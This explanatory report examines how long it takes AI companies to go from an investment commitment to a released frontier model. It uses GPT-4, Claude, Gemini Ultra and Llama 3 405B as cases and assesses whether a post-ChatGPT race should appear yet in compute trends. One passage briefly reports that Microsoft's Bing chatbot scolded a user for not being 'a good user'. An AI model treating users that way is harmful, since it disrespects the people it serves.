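# Lags between AI investment decisions and frontier training runs

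## From an investment decision to a released model

An AI company that wants to train a larger model than before must first obtain chips, a building to house them and the electricity to run them. Months or years can pass between the company's decision to spend the money and the model's public release. OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and rival companies responded with heavy spending of their own. People dispute how much this competition sped up AI progress, and anyone who looks for a speed-up in the data needs to know the length of the delay to judge when it should first appear.

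### Training runs and training compute

The models behind chatbots are neural networks, which consist of billions of adjustable numbers. Training adjusts those numbers, example by example, until the model predicts or answers well. A frontier training run is one of the largest of its time. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* (2025), a database from a research institute that follows trends in AI, defines frontier models as those that were in the top ten by training compute when they came out. The institute's list of database fields still has an older top-five rule, under which Epoch AI marks only 138 of 3,731 models as frontier, so trends at the frontier rest on few data points.

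Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations that a developer uses to train a model, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). Developers often keep the figure to themselves, and Epoch AI has a value for just 38% of the models in its database. Where a developer publishes nothing, the institute can estimate the figure from the hardware:

training compute = number of chips × running time × peak speed per chip × utilization

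Utilization is the share of peak speed that the chips reach in practice, typically 30 to 50% in large runs. The other method counts operations, which for most language models means multiplying six by the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers) and the number of tokens (pieces of text) in training. The two methods roughly agree for Llama 2 70B, a 2023 model from Meta. Its 1.72 million chip-hours at 40% utilization give about 7.7 × 10²³ FLOP, while its 70 billion parameters and 2 trillion tokens give 8.4 × 10²³. Such close agreement depends on Meta having disclosed these details. For GPT-4, OpenAI's March 2023 model, Epoch AI had only second-hand reports of the hardware and duration, and it treats estimates of that kind as uncertain by a factor of about 31 in either direction.

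Under the hardware formula, a company can also increase compute without adding chips by training for longer. Epoch AI found that training time for frontier language models has grown about 1.4-fold a year since 2020, though it expects runs longer than roughly nine months to make little economic sense.

A run has two main phases, pretraining and post-training. In pretraining, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a model learns from billions or trillions of examples of text, images or sound. This phase lasts weeks or months, uses tens or hundreds of thousands of chips, and produces a "base model" with broad knowledge. Post-training then prepares the base model for use. Developers train it further on selected examples, reward answers that people prefer (reinforcement learning from human feedback), or reward answers that a program can verify, such as correct mathematics or working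 code. They alternate between these techniques and tests until the model meets their specifications. Post-training has traditionally needed much less compute than pretraining and much more human labour. Since January 2025, according to the same report, capability gains have come increasingly from post-training and from extra compute at the time of use, and less from larger pretraining runs alone.

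### The dates that a project passes

Seven dates mark the way from a decision to a released model.

| Date | What happens | What outsiders can usually learn |
|---|---|---|
| Decision | Executives agree to spend more | Little; they infer it from later statements |
| Commitment | The company signs a contract, places an order or starts construction | Often public, sometimes with a delay |
| Chip delivery | The chips reach the company or its cloud provider | They infer it from sales figures |
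| Power-on | The building has electricity and the chips run | They infer it from images and permits |
| Start of training | Pretraining begins | Rarely public |
| End of pretraining | The base model is complete | Public for some models |
| Release | Outsiders can use the model | Public |

Real projects can overlap or skip steps in the table. A data center usually comes online building by building, so a company may start training in the first building while contractors are still working on the fourth. A company that rents capacity from a cloud provider skips the construction steps because the provider has already completed them.

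Outsiders have to guess most about the middle of the sequence. When Epoch AI does not know which chips a site holds, it works from estimates of which company owns which chips and assumes one quarter between a chip's sale and its deployment. It tracks construction through satellite photographs, building and air-quality permits, company statements and sometimes thermal images from drones. At Google's data center in Omaha, Nebraska, Epoch AI dates the start of land clearing to 25 November 2021. It inferred that the first building was operational on 8 April 2024 because the roof had been complete for six months and the surrounding equipment had looked complete for five. At another site, it used the number of parked cars as a clue to which buildings were fully running. Even when the power-on date is correct, outsiders may not know who uses the chips, because cloud companies and AI developers often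 keep their rental arrangements secret. Epoch AI lists Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, as the user in Omaha but labels that entry speculative.

Training dates are even harder to find. Epoch AI's database has a training time for 15% of its models, and a duration alone does not show when a run began. Trend charts use release dates partly because they are easy to find, but models are often used before release. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) notes that company staff appear to have used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 before the public had access.

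### Where the clock starts and stops

In a hypothetical example, a company decides in month 0 to build a larger model. It signs the contract for chips and a building in month 4. The chips arrive in month 10, the building has power in month 13, and pretraining runs from month 14 to month 18. Post-training and safety tests take another six months, and the company releases the model in month 24.

The delay to release is 24 months measured from the decision, 20 from the signature, 11 from power-on and 10 from the start of training. If employees had the model from month 20, the time from signature to first use is 16 months. All of these figures are correct for the same project, but each measures a different interval, and using one in place of another leads to mistakes.

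Suppose the company made its investment decision in December 2022, in response to ChatGPT, and released the model in December 2024. An analyst who has read that such projects take 11 months, and has not noticed that the count began at power-on, will look for the effect in November 2023, 13 months too early.

Here, lead time is the time from commitment to a working chip, building or power connection, and total lag is the time from commitment to the release of the model that the company trained with that capacity. Both start at the commitment rather than the decision because contracts, orders and construction sites leave records. They therefore omit the weeks or months of deliberation and negotiation before the signature, four months in the invented case. Usage elsewhere varies. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* applies "lead time" to the whole span from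 planning a project to deploying the model, and acknowledges that a precise definition is hard. For a chip factory, it measures from when investors can credibly signal that they will pay to somewhere between the first chips and production at full capacity.

In Epoch AI's database, a model's date is the day of its publication, announcement or release, so the compute that the invented company used in months 14 to 18 would enter a trend chart at month 24.

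### The launch of ChatGPT as the reference date

OpenAI presented ChatGPT as a modest release. Willison (2025) quotes the announcement of 30 November 2022 by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, who called it "an early demo" and "very much a research release". Willison also cites a *Forbes* article of February 2023, which reported that OpenAI had nearly not released ChatGPT and that Greg Brockman, a co-founder, said none of the staff had been "that enamored" of it. This helps make the release date a useful reference point. If OpenAI's own staff did not foresee the success, rivals are very unlikely to have planned around it, so a contract from before December 2022 was not a reaction to ChatGPT, though it may have been a reaction to something else.

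Soon afterwards, Microsoft put $10 billion into OpenAI, Google hurried to release its chatbot Bard, and large Chinese technology companies started to build chatbots, according to Quartz's *ChatGPT changed the world* (2025). Spending on hardware also rose. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* shows that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter surged in 2023 and has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024. The surge is consistent with a race between companies, but it doesn't show how many of those chips they would have bought anyway.

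The race effect is the part of AI progress that would not have happened, or not so soon, without the competition that followed ChatGPT. To detect it, analysts look for a trend break, a lasting change in the growth rate of a series such as training compute. The older growth rate was already steep. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* puts the growth of compute in frontier models at around five times a year, so a race effect has to show up as growth faster than that.

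### The central argument

1. Competition among AI companies intensified after 30 November 2022, and some of them decided to spend more than they had planned.
2. New capacity takes time. Manufacturers have to make and deliver the chips, and large sites need new buildings and power, which commonly takes a year or more.
3. Training, post-training and testing add further months after the capacity is ready.
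4. Models released soon after ChatGPT therefore ran mostly on capacity that companies had committed to before its launch. GPT-4 is the plainest case, since OpenAI finished pretraining it in August 2022.
5. Charts that date models by release show these earlier decisions for as long as the delay lasts.
6. The absence of a trend break in early data is therefore weak evidence against a race effect.

Let *d* be the time from the launch of ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 to a company's new commitment, and *L* the total lag. The first model that reflects the race comes out *d* + *L* after the launch, which in the invented case is 4 + 20 = 24 months, or the end of November 2024. Before then, the chart would look the same whether the race had a large effect or none, so it gives no reason to prefer either explanation. A visible break in the trend takes longer than *d* + *L* to appear, because a single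 large model may be an outlier and it takes several models to establish a change in growth rate.

A delay like this could explain why no break appeared in the data soon after the launch, but it isn't evidence that a race effect exists. By October 2026 more than 46 months had passed since the launch, so if there is still no break in current data, the explanation must be a longer delay than the hypothetical company's or something else.

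### Three ways the argument could fail

OpenAI published GPT-3 in 2020, so other developers had reasons to build similar language models well before ChatGPT launched in November 2022. *Drivers of large language model diffusion* examines what helped developers build models like GPT-3. If companies were already racing in 2021, the baseline includes part of the competition. Comparing growth before and after November 2022 would then miss that part, and might show no clean break at any date. Records of orders and construction from 2020 to 2022 are more direct evidence of this than release dates, but a company may have cleared land in 2021, as Google did in Omaha, for reasons unrelated to a race in language models.

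**Companies moved faster than construction usually allows.** A developer can rent chips that a cloud provider already has, with almost no delay for runs of modest size. It can also outbid others for chips that are close to delivery, extend a run by some weeks, or take chips away from other work. According to Epoch AI's article on lead times, a laboratory can keep enlarging its runs for a year or two by giving training a bigger share of its compute. Construction can also go much faster than usual. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, completed its Colossus cluster in 122 days. If such shortcuts were common and large, a race effect on training compute should have appeared early, and its absence in 2023 and 2024 would count against a strong effect after all.

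**Capabilities rose without new capacity.** Some improvements don't need the new chips and buildings described in step 2. OpenAI (2022) made ChatGPT, the product that set off the race, by post-training a model from its GPT-3.5 series that had finished training in early 2022, more than half a year before ChatGPT's release. Human trainers wrote sample conversations and ranked alternative answers, and reinforcement learning then pushed the model towards the answers they preferred.

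Ideas also spread faster than hardware can be built. After OpenAI released o1, its first "reasoning" model, which works through a problem in explicit steps before answering, several laboratories released similar models within months, sometimes using several times less training compute, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs*. Competition could speed up such imitation and push companies to release finished models sooner, neither of which requires new construction. Some developers may catch up through distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that this cannot directly advance the best capabilities, because the stronger model has to exist first.

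A race effect of this third kind could raise benchmark scores while training compute stayed on its old trend. The delay can explain why there is no break in the early compute data, but it would then be a much weaker explanation for the lack of one in early capability data. The two kinds of series therefore need separate estimates of when a break should appear.

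## GPT-4: a model trained before ChatGPT was released

OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023, three and a half months after ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's own documents and testimony in a lawsuit three years later, the funding, the supercomputer and the pretraining all came before ChatGPT's launch. A chart of release dates would still put GPT-4 among the models that a race could have affected.

### Two years of preparation

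In its March 2023 announcement of GPT-4, OpenAI wrote that it had spent the past two years rebuilding its "deep learning stack", the software and methods for running training on many chips at once, and designing a supercomputer with Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. It said it had trained GPT-3.5 a year earlier as a "test run" of the system and fixed the faults it found, and that GPT-4's own run was then unusually stable. The rebuilding therefore began around March 2021 and the test run took place around March 2022, though both dates rely on round figures from a product announcement and could be off by some months. Most of GPT-4's training text ends in September 2021, so OpenAI must have collected it after that, probably soon after.

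The later dates are more certain. OpenAI wrote in its *GPT-4 System Card*, which covers the model's risks and the work to reduce them, that GPT-4 "finished training in August of 2022". That month it also began recruiting outside experts, eventually more than 50, to search for dangerous behaviour. It ran its own adversarial tests on the launch version on 10 March 2023, and Fortune (2023) reported the release four days later.

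OpenAI did not publish when the run began. A day after the release, Robert_AIZI (2023), in *GPT-4*, collected what outsiders then knew. In a comment on that post, the writer Gwern guessed that training had taken about six months, which would put its start around February 2022. He had no document to support the guess, though that date roughly fits a test run that ended early that year.

The size of the run is also uncertain. OpenAI withheld the model's size, hardware and training compute from its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), citing the "competitive landscape" and safety. The widely repeated figure of about 25,000 Nvidia A100 chips is an outside estimate that the report does not confirm. The dates given here do not depend on that estimate.

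### Microsoft's money and the length of the lag

Microsoft paid for the computers. OpenAI (2023) confirmed that Microsoft had invested in 2019 and 2021, and that the two companies had built several supercomputers, which OpenAI used to train all of its models. OpenAI gave no amounts, but Quartz (2026), covering the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Microsoft, put the investments at $1 billion in 2019, $2 billion in 2021 and $10 billion in 2023. Fortune (2023) had reported before the trial that Microsoft committed $2 billion more after its first billion, which agrees with the 2021 figure. The American Bazaar dates the announcement of the first partnership to July 2019. None of these accounts gives the month of the 2021 deal, so a lag measured from it can only be stated as a range.

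Microsoft supplied OpenAI with custom-built supercomputers as well as cash. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, testified that each deal had both an investment component and a technology component, according to Piedmont Exedra (2026). GeekWire reported that Nadella called the decision a "one-way door" because Microsoft could not build one supercomputer for itself and another for OpenAI, so it diverted scarce computing capacity from its own AI teams. The dates of the deals are therefore reasonable, if rough, stand-ins for the commitment date, even though investing in a company is not the same as ordering chips.

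Counted in calendar months, the lags are:

| Starting point | To the end of training, August 2022 | To release, March 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Partnership announced, July 2019 | 37 | 44 |
| Second investment, some time in 2021 | 8 to 19 | 15 to 26 |
| Work on the new stack and supercomputer begins, about March 2021 | 17 | 24 |
| GPT-3.5 test run, about March 2022 | 5 | 12 |

Counting from the 2019 deal gives a lag of 44 months, which is too long because the first billion went at least partly into an earlier machine. AIwire's *Microsoft Solidifies Multi-year, Multi-billion Investment in OpenAI* (2023) quotes a Microsoft statement that the company announced a first supercomputer, among the world's five fastest, in 2020 and then built several more AI systems. The 12 months from the test run are too short a lag, since the system already worked by then. The most plausible total lag is about 24 months,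 counted from when OpenAI says the work began, and the 2021 investment gives a range on both sides of that figure. However, no public document ties the $2 billion to this supercomputer, and the 24-month estimate relies on OpenAI's phrase "the past two years".

If GPT-3.5 ran on the new supercomputer, designing and building the supercomputer took about a year at most. But OpenAI wrote only that it had tested "the system", which could mean the software alone.

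Committing that much money two years ahead makes sense only for a company that trusts a larger run to produce a better model. Researchers had grounds for that trust well before 2021. Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) recounts that several people who later founded Anthropic, a rival of OpenAI, worked out "scaling laws" in 2019. These are formulas that relate a model's performance to its size and the amount of training data. For GPT-4, OpenAI used a formula of this kind:

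*L*(*C*) = *aC*^*b* + *c*

*C* is the training compute and *L* is the model's final loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text. The constants *a*, *b* and *c* come from fitting the formula to small models, and *c* is the part of the loss that no amount of compute removes. OpenAI predicted the loss of the full run with high accuracy from models trained with at most one ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. It made this forecast shortly after the run had started, so the forecast can't have prompted the investment, but it indicates how predictable the gains from more compute had become by 2022.

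### What "finished training" means

Taken literally, the phrase "finished training in August of 2022" would mean that the model OpenAI released in March was the same one it had in August. Robert_AIZI found the phrase unclear and asked why OpenAI had not written "pretraining" if it meant that.

The system card compares GPT-4-early, which OpenAI had tuned to follow instructions, with GPT-4-launch, which it had tuned further to be helpful and harmless. OpenAI retrained the model after the experts' tests. To reduce false statements, it trained on ChatGPT conversations that users had flagged as not factual. ChatGPT launched on 30 November 2022, so some of GPT-4's training happened after that date. This suggests that pretraining ended in August 2022 and post-training continued until early 2023.

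How much of GPT-4's ability already existed in August depends on the test. In the technical report, OpenAI found that the base model and the post-trained model did equally well, on average, on the multiple-choice exam questions it tried. The announcement adds that learning from human feedback lowers exam results unless developers work to prevent this. Truthfulness changed much more. OpenAI reports accuracy of around 60% on tests such as TruthfulQA, which poses questions that invite popular misconceptions, against 30% for an earlier version. The Alignment Research Center, an outside group, had tested earlier versions for signs that the model could act on its own. The final model had a longer context length (the amount of text it can take in at once) than those versions and solved some problems better.

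August 2022, when pretraining ended, is the appropriate date for GPT-4's training compute, since pretraining uses most of the operations. A chart that uses the release date places the end of the run seven months too late, and its start 13 months too late if Gwern's guess is right. Pretraining ended at least three months before ChatGPT's launch and GPT-4 was released more than three months after it, so a comparison of growth rates before and after the launch would wrongly count GPT-4's compute as post-launch if it used release dates.

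### Whether OpenAI could have released it earlier

How far OpenAI could have shortened the seven months between pretraining and release is a matter of dispute.

OpenAI said that some of the delay was deliberate. It spent six months on safety research, risk assessment and further work on the model, partly because it worried about "racing dynamics", in which a launch could push rivals to hurry, lower their safety standards and speed up the arrival of powerful AI. It hired forecasters to estimate how different ways of launching would affect this, and they predicted that either waiting another six months or launching more quietly would reduce the acceleration. OpenAI launched without the extra wait. People who think the model could have come out in 2022 also say that OpenAI could probably have tuned GPT-4 by November about as well as it had tuned GPT-3.5 for ChatGPT, which users easily got to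 break its rules.

Others doubt that GPT-4 was fit for release in 2022. GPT-4-early could help a user plan attacks or find websites that sold illegal goods, and OpenAI only began recruiting outside testers in August. Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which ran on GPT-4 before the model's official release, scolded a user in February 2023 for not having been "a good user". That suggests the tuning was still unfinished, at least in Microsoft's version. OpenAI may also have been short of chips to serve the public. Even in March, it expected to be "severely capacity constrained", and it capped paying subscribers' use of the model.

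The disagreement is partly about how well a model has to behave before release, and OpenAI's documents can't settle that. If OpenAI had released GPT-4 on the same day as ChatGPT, the total lag would have shrunk only from 24 months to about 20, and the compute would have been the same. The four months matter more for capability charts, because they are long enough to change which company appears to lead.

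### Models that companies held back

Like OpenAI, Anthropic had an unreleased model in 2022. It trained the first version of Claude that spring and decided to use it for safety research "rather than public deployments", according to an essay it published on 8 March 2023. By then it had begun to deploy Claude because the gap between the model and the best publicly available systems had narrowed.

The gap between Claude's training in spring 2022 and its release in March 2023 was 10 to 12 months, longer than GPT-4's. Anthropic gave its reasons in the same essay. It wanted to study the most capable models because some safety problems and methods appear only at large scale, but it didn't want its research to speed up the deployment of dangerous systems, so it generally did not publish its work on making models more capable. This is the company's description of its own motives, and the Claude that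 customers received in 2023 may have differed from the first version. Still, the company had little reason to invent an early training date, and its account explains why a chart by release date would put Claude about a year too late.

Google also held models back, for a more commercial reason. Fortune (2023), citing CNBC, reported in January 2023 that executives at Alphabet, Google's parent company, were withholding models similar to ChatGPT because they thought the damage to the company's reputation from a faulty product would outweigh the benefits of a public release.

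Once ChatGPT was public, withholding a similar model did less to slow the field and lost a company more customers. Anthropic said it deployed Claude because the gap between it and the public state of the art had become smaller, which is a reaction to other companies' releases, although Anthropic named none of them. A burst of strong models in early 2023 could therefore be an early race effect, but it would show companies releasing work they had already done and would be little evidence of whether they were training faster.

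### Rivalry before ChatGPT

One objection to treating GPT-4 as free of race effects is that the decisions behind it were already part of a race, so no earlier period can serve as an example of AI progress without competition.

There is good evidence for the rivalry. Ilya Sutskever, a founder of OpenAI and formerly its chief scientist, testified in 2026 about the company's AI beating an elite human player at a video game in August 2017. According to Piedmont Exedra, he described the win as a sign that OpenAI could compete with Google's DeepMind, and said it made the founders realise they would "need a big computer". The search for money to pay for one led to years of argument over OpenAI's structure, and in 2019 to the for-profit subsidiary that signed the Microsoft deals.

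Microsoft also feared falling behind. Fortune (2024) describes a four-page email that Kevin Scott, its chief technology officer, sent to Nadella and co-founder Bill Gates, saying he was afraid the company was far behind in AI and losing ground. OpenAI and two Google laboratories, DeepMind and Google Brain, had struck him with "the scale of their ambition". Microsoft first invested in OpenAI the same year Scott sent the email. DeepMind had the money to pursue its ambitions, spending $3.8 billion between 2017 and 2021, according to a January 2023 Fortune article.

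Gwern's comment is some evidence on the other side. He thought OpenAI had "no genuine competition" in 2020 and the first half of 2021, because the companies with comparable models were not releasing them and the public alternatives were not clearly better. This, he thought, explained why no GPT-4 appeared in that period, but he found the absence of a successor in 2021 and 2022 harder to explain. Another participant in the discussion pointed to the work of building a new supercomputer and systems to serve customers, and a third pointed to disruption from the pandemic. If Gwern is right, companies competed in research and for access to computers before 2022, but hardly at all for users.

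The usual reply to the objection is that the baseline period can include competition, since the race effect covers only the change after ChatGPT. Suppose, for illustration, that training compute grew fivefold a year up to 2022 and sevenfold a year from 2025. The new competition might then explain the increase from fivefold to sevenfold, however much of the fivefold growth came from earlier competition. GPT-4 can therefore be part of the baseline even though Microsoft had a competitive motive for funding it.

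This reply is sound as a definition, but it assumes that the old growth rate would have continued without ChatGPT. That rate had not always been constant. According to Anthropic's essay, the compute of the largest models grew about tenfold a year in the mid-2010s, double the rate that Epoch AI gives for frontier models, although the two figures may not cover comparable sets of models. Without ChatGPT, growth might also have slowed after 2022 for lack of money, in which case the race could partly explain a steady trend.

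Microsoft's third investment in OpenAI shows how hard it is to separate plans made before ChatGPT from those made after it. The $10 billion came in January 2023, less than two months after ChatGPT's launch, but GeekWire reported that Microsoft was already preparing in April 2022, seven months before the launch, to put $10 billion more into OpenAI. Nadella wrote in an internal email at the time that he did not want Microsoft to become IBM while OpenAI became the next Microsoft. IBM had relied on the young Microsoft as a partner in the early days of the personal computer, and Microsoft later outgrew it.

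Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, did not send the board a memo about the deal's expected returns until January 2023. ChatGPT may have made the board more willing to approve the deal, or improved the terms for OpenAI, but the plan predated it. Models trained with that money are therefore not a clean measure of the race either, even if they came out years after ChatGPT's launch.

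## Google's Gemini and Meta's Llama 3: runs on chips already owned or ordered

A company that wanted to answer ChatGPT in 2023 could do so without waiting for a new data center. It could take chips from other work, link chips at several sites, or repurpose chips it had already ordered. Google released its answer, Gemini, in December 2023, and Meta released the largest version of Llama 3 in July 2024. Both companies were reacting to ChatGPT by then, but much of their hardware came from decisions they had made for other reasons.

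### From "code red" to Gemini

Three weeks after ChatGPT's launch, the New York Times reported that Google's management had declared a "code red", a story Hemmadi (2022) summarised on 21 December in *Google faces chatbot challenge to search dominance*. According to 9to5Google's *Google at ‘code red’ over ChatGPT*, Google moved staff from various departments to new AI prototypes and products for the months before a conference expected in May. Accounts of chief executive Sundar Pichai's role differ. Goldman (2025), in *Sam Altman declares ‘Code Red’ as Google’s Gemini surges*, credits him with the declaration. In April 2023, however, Fortune (2023) reported that he had denied using the phrase himself, but had not denied that someone had used it.

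Moving staff to new products is cheaper and quicker than committing a large share of the company's chips to one training run. The evidence for that second step comes from spring 2023. On 20 April, Fortune (2023) covered Pichai's note to staff about combining Google's two leading AI laboratories, Google Brain and DeepMind. Victor's *How Google is Planning to Beat OpenAI* says the aim was to catch up with OpenAI and then overtake it, and describes the two teams as having distinct cultures and code. Demis Hassabis, who leads the merged laboratory, Google DeepMind, has since given another reason. In interview remarks published by Fortune (2026), he said that even Google did not have enough compute for two frontier projects at once.

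On 10 May, less than three weeks after the merger, Pichai announced at Google's developer conference that Gemini was still in training. Google must have prepared the data and software and done smaller trial runs before training began, so the project almost certainly started while the laboratories were still separate. The merger probably gave the project more people and chips.

Victor reported that Google planned to release the models that autumn. Google announced Gemini 1.0 on 6 December 2023 in three sizes: Ultra, Pro and Nano. The public could use Pro that day through the chatbot Bard. Ultra, the largest model and the relevant one for a chart of training compute, reached the public on 8 February 2024. The table gives the time from each event to both dates, rounded to half a month.

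| Starting point | Months to the announcement, December 2023 | Months to public access to Ultra, February 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT's launch, 30 November 2022 | 12 | 14.5 |
| "Code red" report, 21 December 2022 | 11.5 | 13.5 |
| Merger, 20 April 2023 | 7.5 | 9.5 |
| Gemini "in training", 10 May 2023 | 7 | 9 |

These figures do not cover the total lag, because Google has not published when it committed the money for the chips. They show that a company with hardware in place needed about a year to go from wanting to compete to having a finished model. Some of that speed came from rushing. Fortune, citing Bloomberg, reported in April 2023 that Google was accepting compromises on misinformation and other harms to catch up with ChatGPT, and that some of its workers felt demoralised.

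### Gemini's chips

Google designs its own AI chips, called TPUs (tensor processing units), and does not depend on Nvidia for its largest runs. *Gemini* (Gemini Team, 2023) reports that Google trained Gemini Ultra on a large fleet of TPUv4 chips that it owned, in several data centers. The paper's description of the training hardware omits the number of chips and the dates of the run, so outsiders can only estimate Ultra's training compute.

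Gemini Ultra's use of TPUv4 chips suggests that Google paid for the hardware before ChatGPT's launch. Google had been installing TPUv4s since 2020, and it already had a newer type, the TPUv5e, which the team used for some of the Gemini models. Google could have added more TPUv4s after the launch, but the run was already under way in May 2023, so it had at most five months to order, make and install them. The run probably didn't use new buildings either. Epoch AI followed construction at Google's Omaha site by satellite, and the first building there began operating around April 2024, after Ultra's release.

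Instead, Google combined chips it already had. It installs TPUv4 chips in groups of 4,096, called SuperPods, and it trained Ultra by linking SuperPods in different data centers. Within a SuperPod, each chip computed part of the model, which requires constant, very fast communication. Each SuperPod worked through different examples and then combined its results with the others, so less information had to travel between SuperPods. Linking at least two SuperPods implies roughly 8,000 chips, and the real number may be several times higher.

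The team also got more out of each chip. When a chip fails during a large training run, the whole run stops and must restart from a saved copy of the model. Google had previously written these copies to storage at regular intervals. For Gemini, it kept spare copies in the machines' memory, which let a run restart much faster. The share of time its largest training job spent on useful new work, which the team calls goodput, rose from 85% to 97%. That is about 14% more useful computing from the same chips.

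### An order for short videos

Meta had no chips of its own design for training large language models, so it bought Nvidia's. It trained Llama 3 mainly on H100s, the successor to the A100 and the chip that most AI companies wanted in 2023.

In *Mark Zuckerberg*, an interview from April 2024, Patel asked Meta's chief executive how he had known to buy H100s, Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs) for AI, so early. Patel assumed that Meta began buying them in 2022, when its share price was falling and investors disliked its spending. Zuckerberg neither confirmed nor corrected the date. He said Meta needed GPUs for Reels, the short-video feature it was using to try to catch up with TikTok. Facebook and Instagram had mostly ranked posts from people a user already followed, perhaps thousands of candidates. Recommending videos from strangers meant choosing from hundreds of millions, and Meta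 didn't have enough GPUs to train the models for this as fast as it wanted. Zuckerberg decided to order enough for Reels and the feed, and then to double the order in case something else came along.

Zuckerberg told Patel that he had expected the next big use to involve training large models, but probably for recommending content rather than for a chatbot. He also said that Meta placed the order because it had fallen behind on Reels. He was recalling this after the purchase already looked wise, and the detail about doubling the order in particular makes a good story. Still, an executive who wanted credit for predicting the AI boom would have had little reason to say that he bought the chips for video recommendations.

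The date of Meta's order is less certain than the reason for it. Nvidia announced the H100 in March 2022, so Meta is unlikely to have ordered it much earlier. If Patel's year is right, Meta placed the order between March and December 2022. Meta's article about its infrastructure supports the account of why it needed GPUs, tracing the company's first serious problems with AI hardware to the short-video boom of the late 2010s (Meta, 2025).

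Zuckerberg told Patel that ChatGPT and the new image generators led Meta to set up a second AI group, alongside its older research laboratory, to build leading models and put them into its products. In a June 2024 engineering post, Meta (2024) wrote that it had recognised a year earlier that it would have to transform its computing fleet to lead in generative AI. The new plan for the chips therefore dates from around mid-2023, at least half a year after the order for Reels, if Meta placed that order in 2022.

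### How a chip order became a cluster

Nvidia designs chips but does not manufacture them. To make an H100, TSMC, a contract manufacturer in Taiwan, first builds the circuits layer by layer on silicon discs called wafers. Wafer production for a chip this advanced takes roughly three months or more, and extra money does little to shorten it because the layers must be made in order.

TSMC then cuts the wafer into separate processors and mounts each one beside stacks of very fast memory, supplied by other manufacturers, on a shared silicon base. This step, called advanced packaging, lets the processor reach its memory quickly enough to keep running without waiting for data. It was the main bottleneck in 2023, because few products had needed it in such volumes and TSMC had to install more equipment. In September 2023 TSMC's chairman, Mark Liu, blamed the shortage of AI chips on packaging capacity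 and expected the shortage to last about a year and a half.

Server manufacturers mount the finished chips in computers, usually eight to a machine, and ship them to the customer. During the shortage, most of the delay came before this step, while customers waited for chips. UBS analysts estimated the wait for an H100 at eight to eleven months in late 2023 and three to four months by February 2024. These estimates cover the whole market, and some buyers may have waited less, because they had ordered in 2022, before the rush, or because Nvidia could favour its largest customers.

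After delivery, Meta still had to fit the servers into existing data halls, whose cooling it had no time to replace. In another June 2024 post, Meta (2024) described how its engineers kept the air cooling, redesigned the servers' mechanical and thermal parts to suit it, and then had to validate the new design before installing it in large numbers. They also moved supporting machines out of the hall to free up space and power, and packed in as many GPU racks as they could.

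Meta designed each cluster to use all the power supplied to a building, which was typically in the low tens of megawatts, according to its 2025 history. A cluster of 24,576 H100s at 700 watts each needs about 17 megawatts for the chips alone. Meta completed two clusters of this size in late 2023.

The engineers also had to choose a network, because thousands of chips working on one model constantly exchange data. Meta had built clusters of up to 16,000 GPUs with InfiniBand, a specialised network technology, but only for research. In its regular data centers it used RoCE, which sends similar traffic over ordinary Ethernet, and its largest RoCE cluster had 4,000 GPUs. Meta built one new cluster with each technology. It designed the InfiniBand cluster to let all chips communicate at full speed, and the RoCE cluster to be quick to build. The quicker design limited traffic between the RoCE cluster's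 eight groups of 3,072 chips to about a seventh of what the chips could send at full speed, so the software had to keep most communication inside a group.

Even then, the clusters did not work well at first. When Meta (2024) announced the two clusters on 12 March 2024, it wrote that a basic operation in which all the chips exchange data ran at anywhere from 10% to 90% of the expected speed, while its small clusters had exceeded 90% immediately. The large clusters also passed 90% after engineers changed how the system assigned jobs to chips and how the network routed traffic.

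If Meta ordered the chips between March and December 2022, it had working clusters 10 to 21 months later. That period includes time in the queue, chip production, preparing the data halls and assembling the network, and some of these steps overlapped. No public record shows how long the servers were in Meta's buildings before engineers had them running as a single cluster.

### The Llama 3 405B run

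Meta released two smaller versions of Llama 3, with 8 and 70 billion parameters, in April 2024, and a 405-billion-parameter version on 23 July. Only the largest was a frontier training run. Meta disclosed much more about it, in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (Llama Team, 2024), than OpenAI had about GPT-4 or Google about Gemini.

The run took 15.6 trillion tokens of text, and both ways of calculating training compute can be applied to it. Counting operations gives

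6 × 405 billion parameters × 15.6 trillion tokens ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP,

which is the figure that Meta published and almost 50 times the compute of the largest Llama 2. The hardware formula then gives an estimate of the duration, which Meta did not state. The team used up to 16,384 H100s, two thirds of the RoCE cluster, and each chip did about 400 trillion operations per second, or 41% of its peak:

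16,384 chips × 400 trillion FLOP per second ≈ 6.6 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per second.

At that speed the whole run would take about 67 days without interruptions. In one 54-day stretch Meta counted 466 interruptions, more than eight a day, mostly because of faulty hardware. The software usually restarted the run automatically, and useful training still filled more than 90% of the time, which puts the total at about 75 days at most. The 54 days cover only the period for which Meta listed the interruptions, though they are sometimes taken for the length of the run.

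The run may have been longer, because Meta also used a setup of 8,192 chips and did not publish how much of the training ran on it. If Meta used that setup for everything except the final stage, in which the model learned to handle long documents, the run would have lasted about 135 days.

The training run for the largest Llama 3 model began by 12 March 2024. Meta wrote that day that it was training Llama 3 on the RoCE cluster, and its June post identifies that cluster as the one for the largest model. In mid-April, Zuckerberg told Patel that the 405-billion-parameter model was still in training and was keeping the GPUs fully occupied. The run therefore began no earlier than about the start of February if it took 75 days, or early December 2023 if it took 135 days. A later start seems more likely, since Meta finished the clusters only in late 2023 and had to tune them, but the evidence doesn't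 settle it.

On the 75-day estimate, pretraining ended between mid-April and late May, which left about two to three months for the rest of the post-training and the tests. GPT-4 took seven months from the end of pretraining to release. Meta's post-training method was simpler than OpenAI's reinforcement learning. Meta trained the model in six rounds on good answers and on pairs of answers that people or models had ranked. It may have started some of this work on its smaller models.

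| Starting point | Months to release, July 2024 |
|---|---|
| Order for Reels, between March and December 2022 | 19 to 28 |
| Decision to transform the fleet for generative AI, about mid-2023 | 13 |
| Clusters complete, late 2023 | 7 to 9 |
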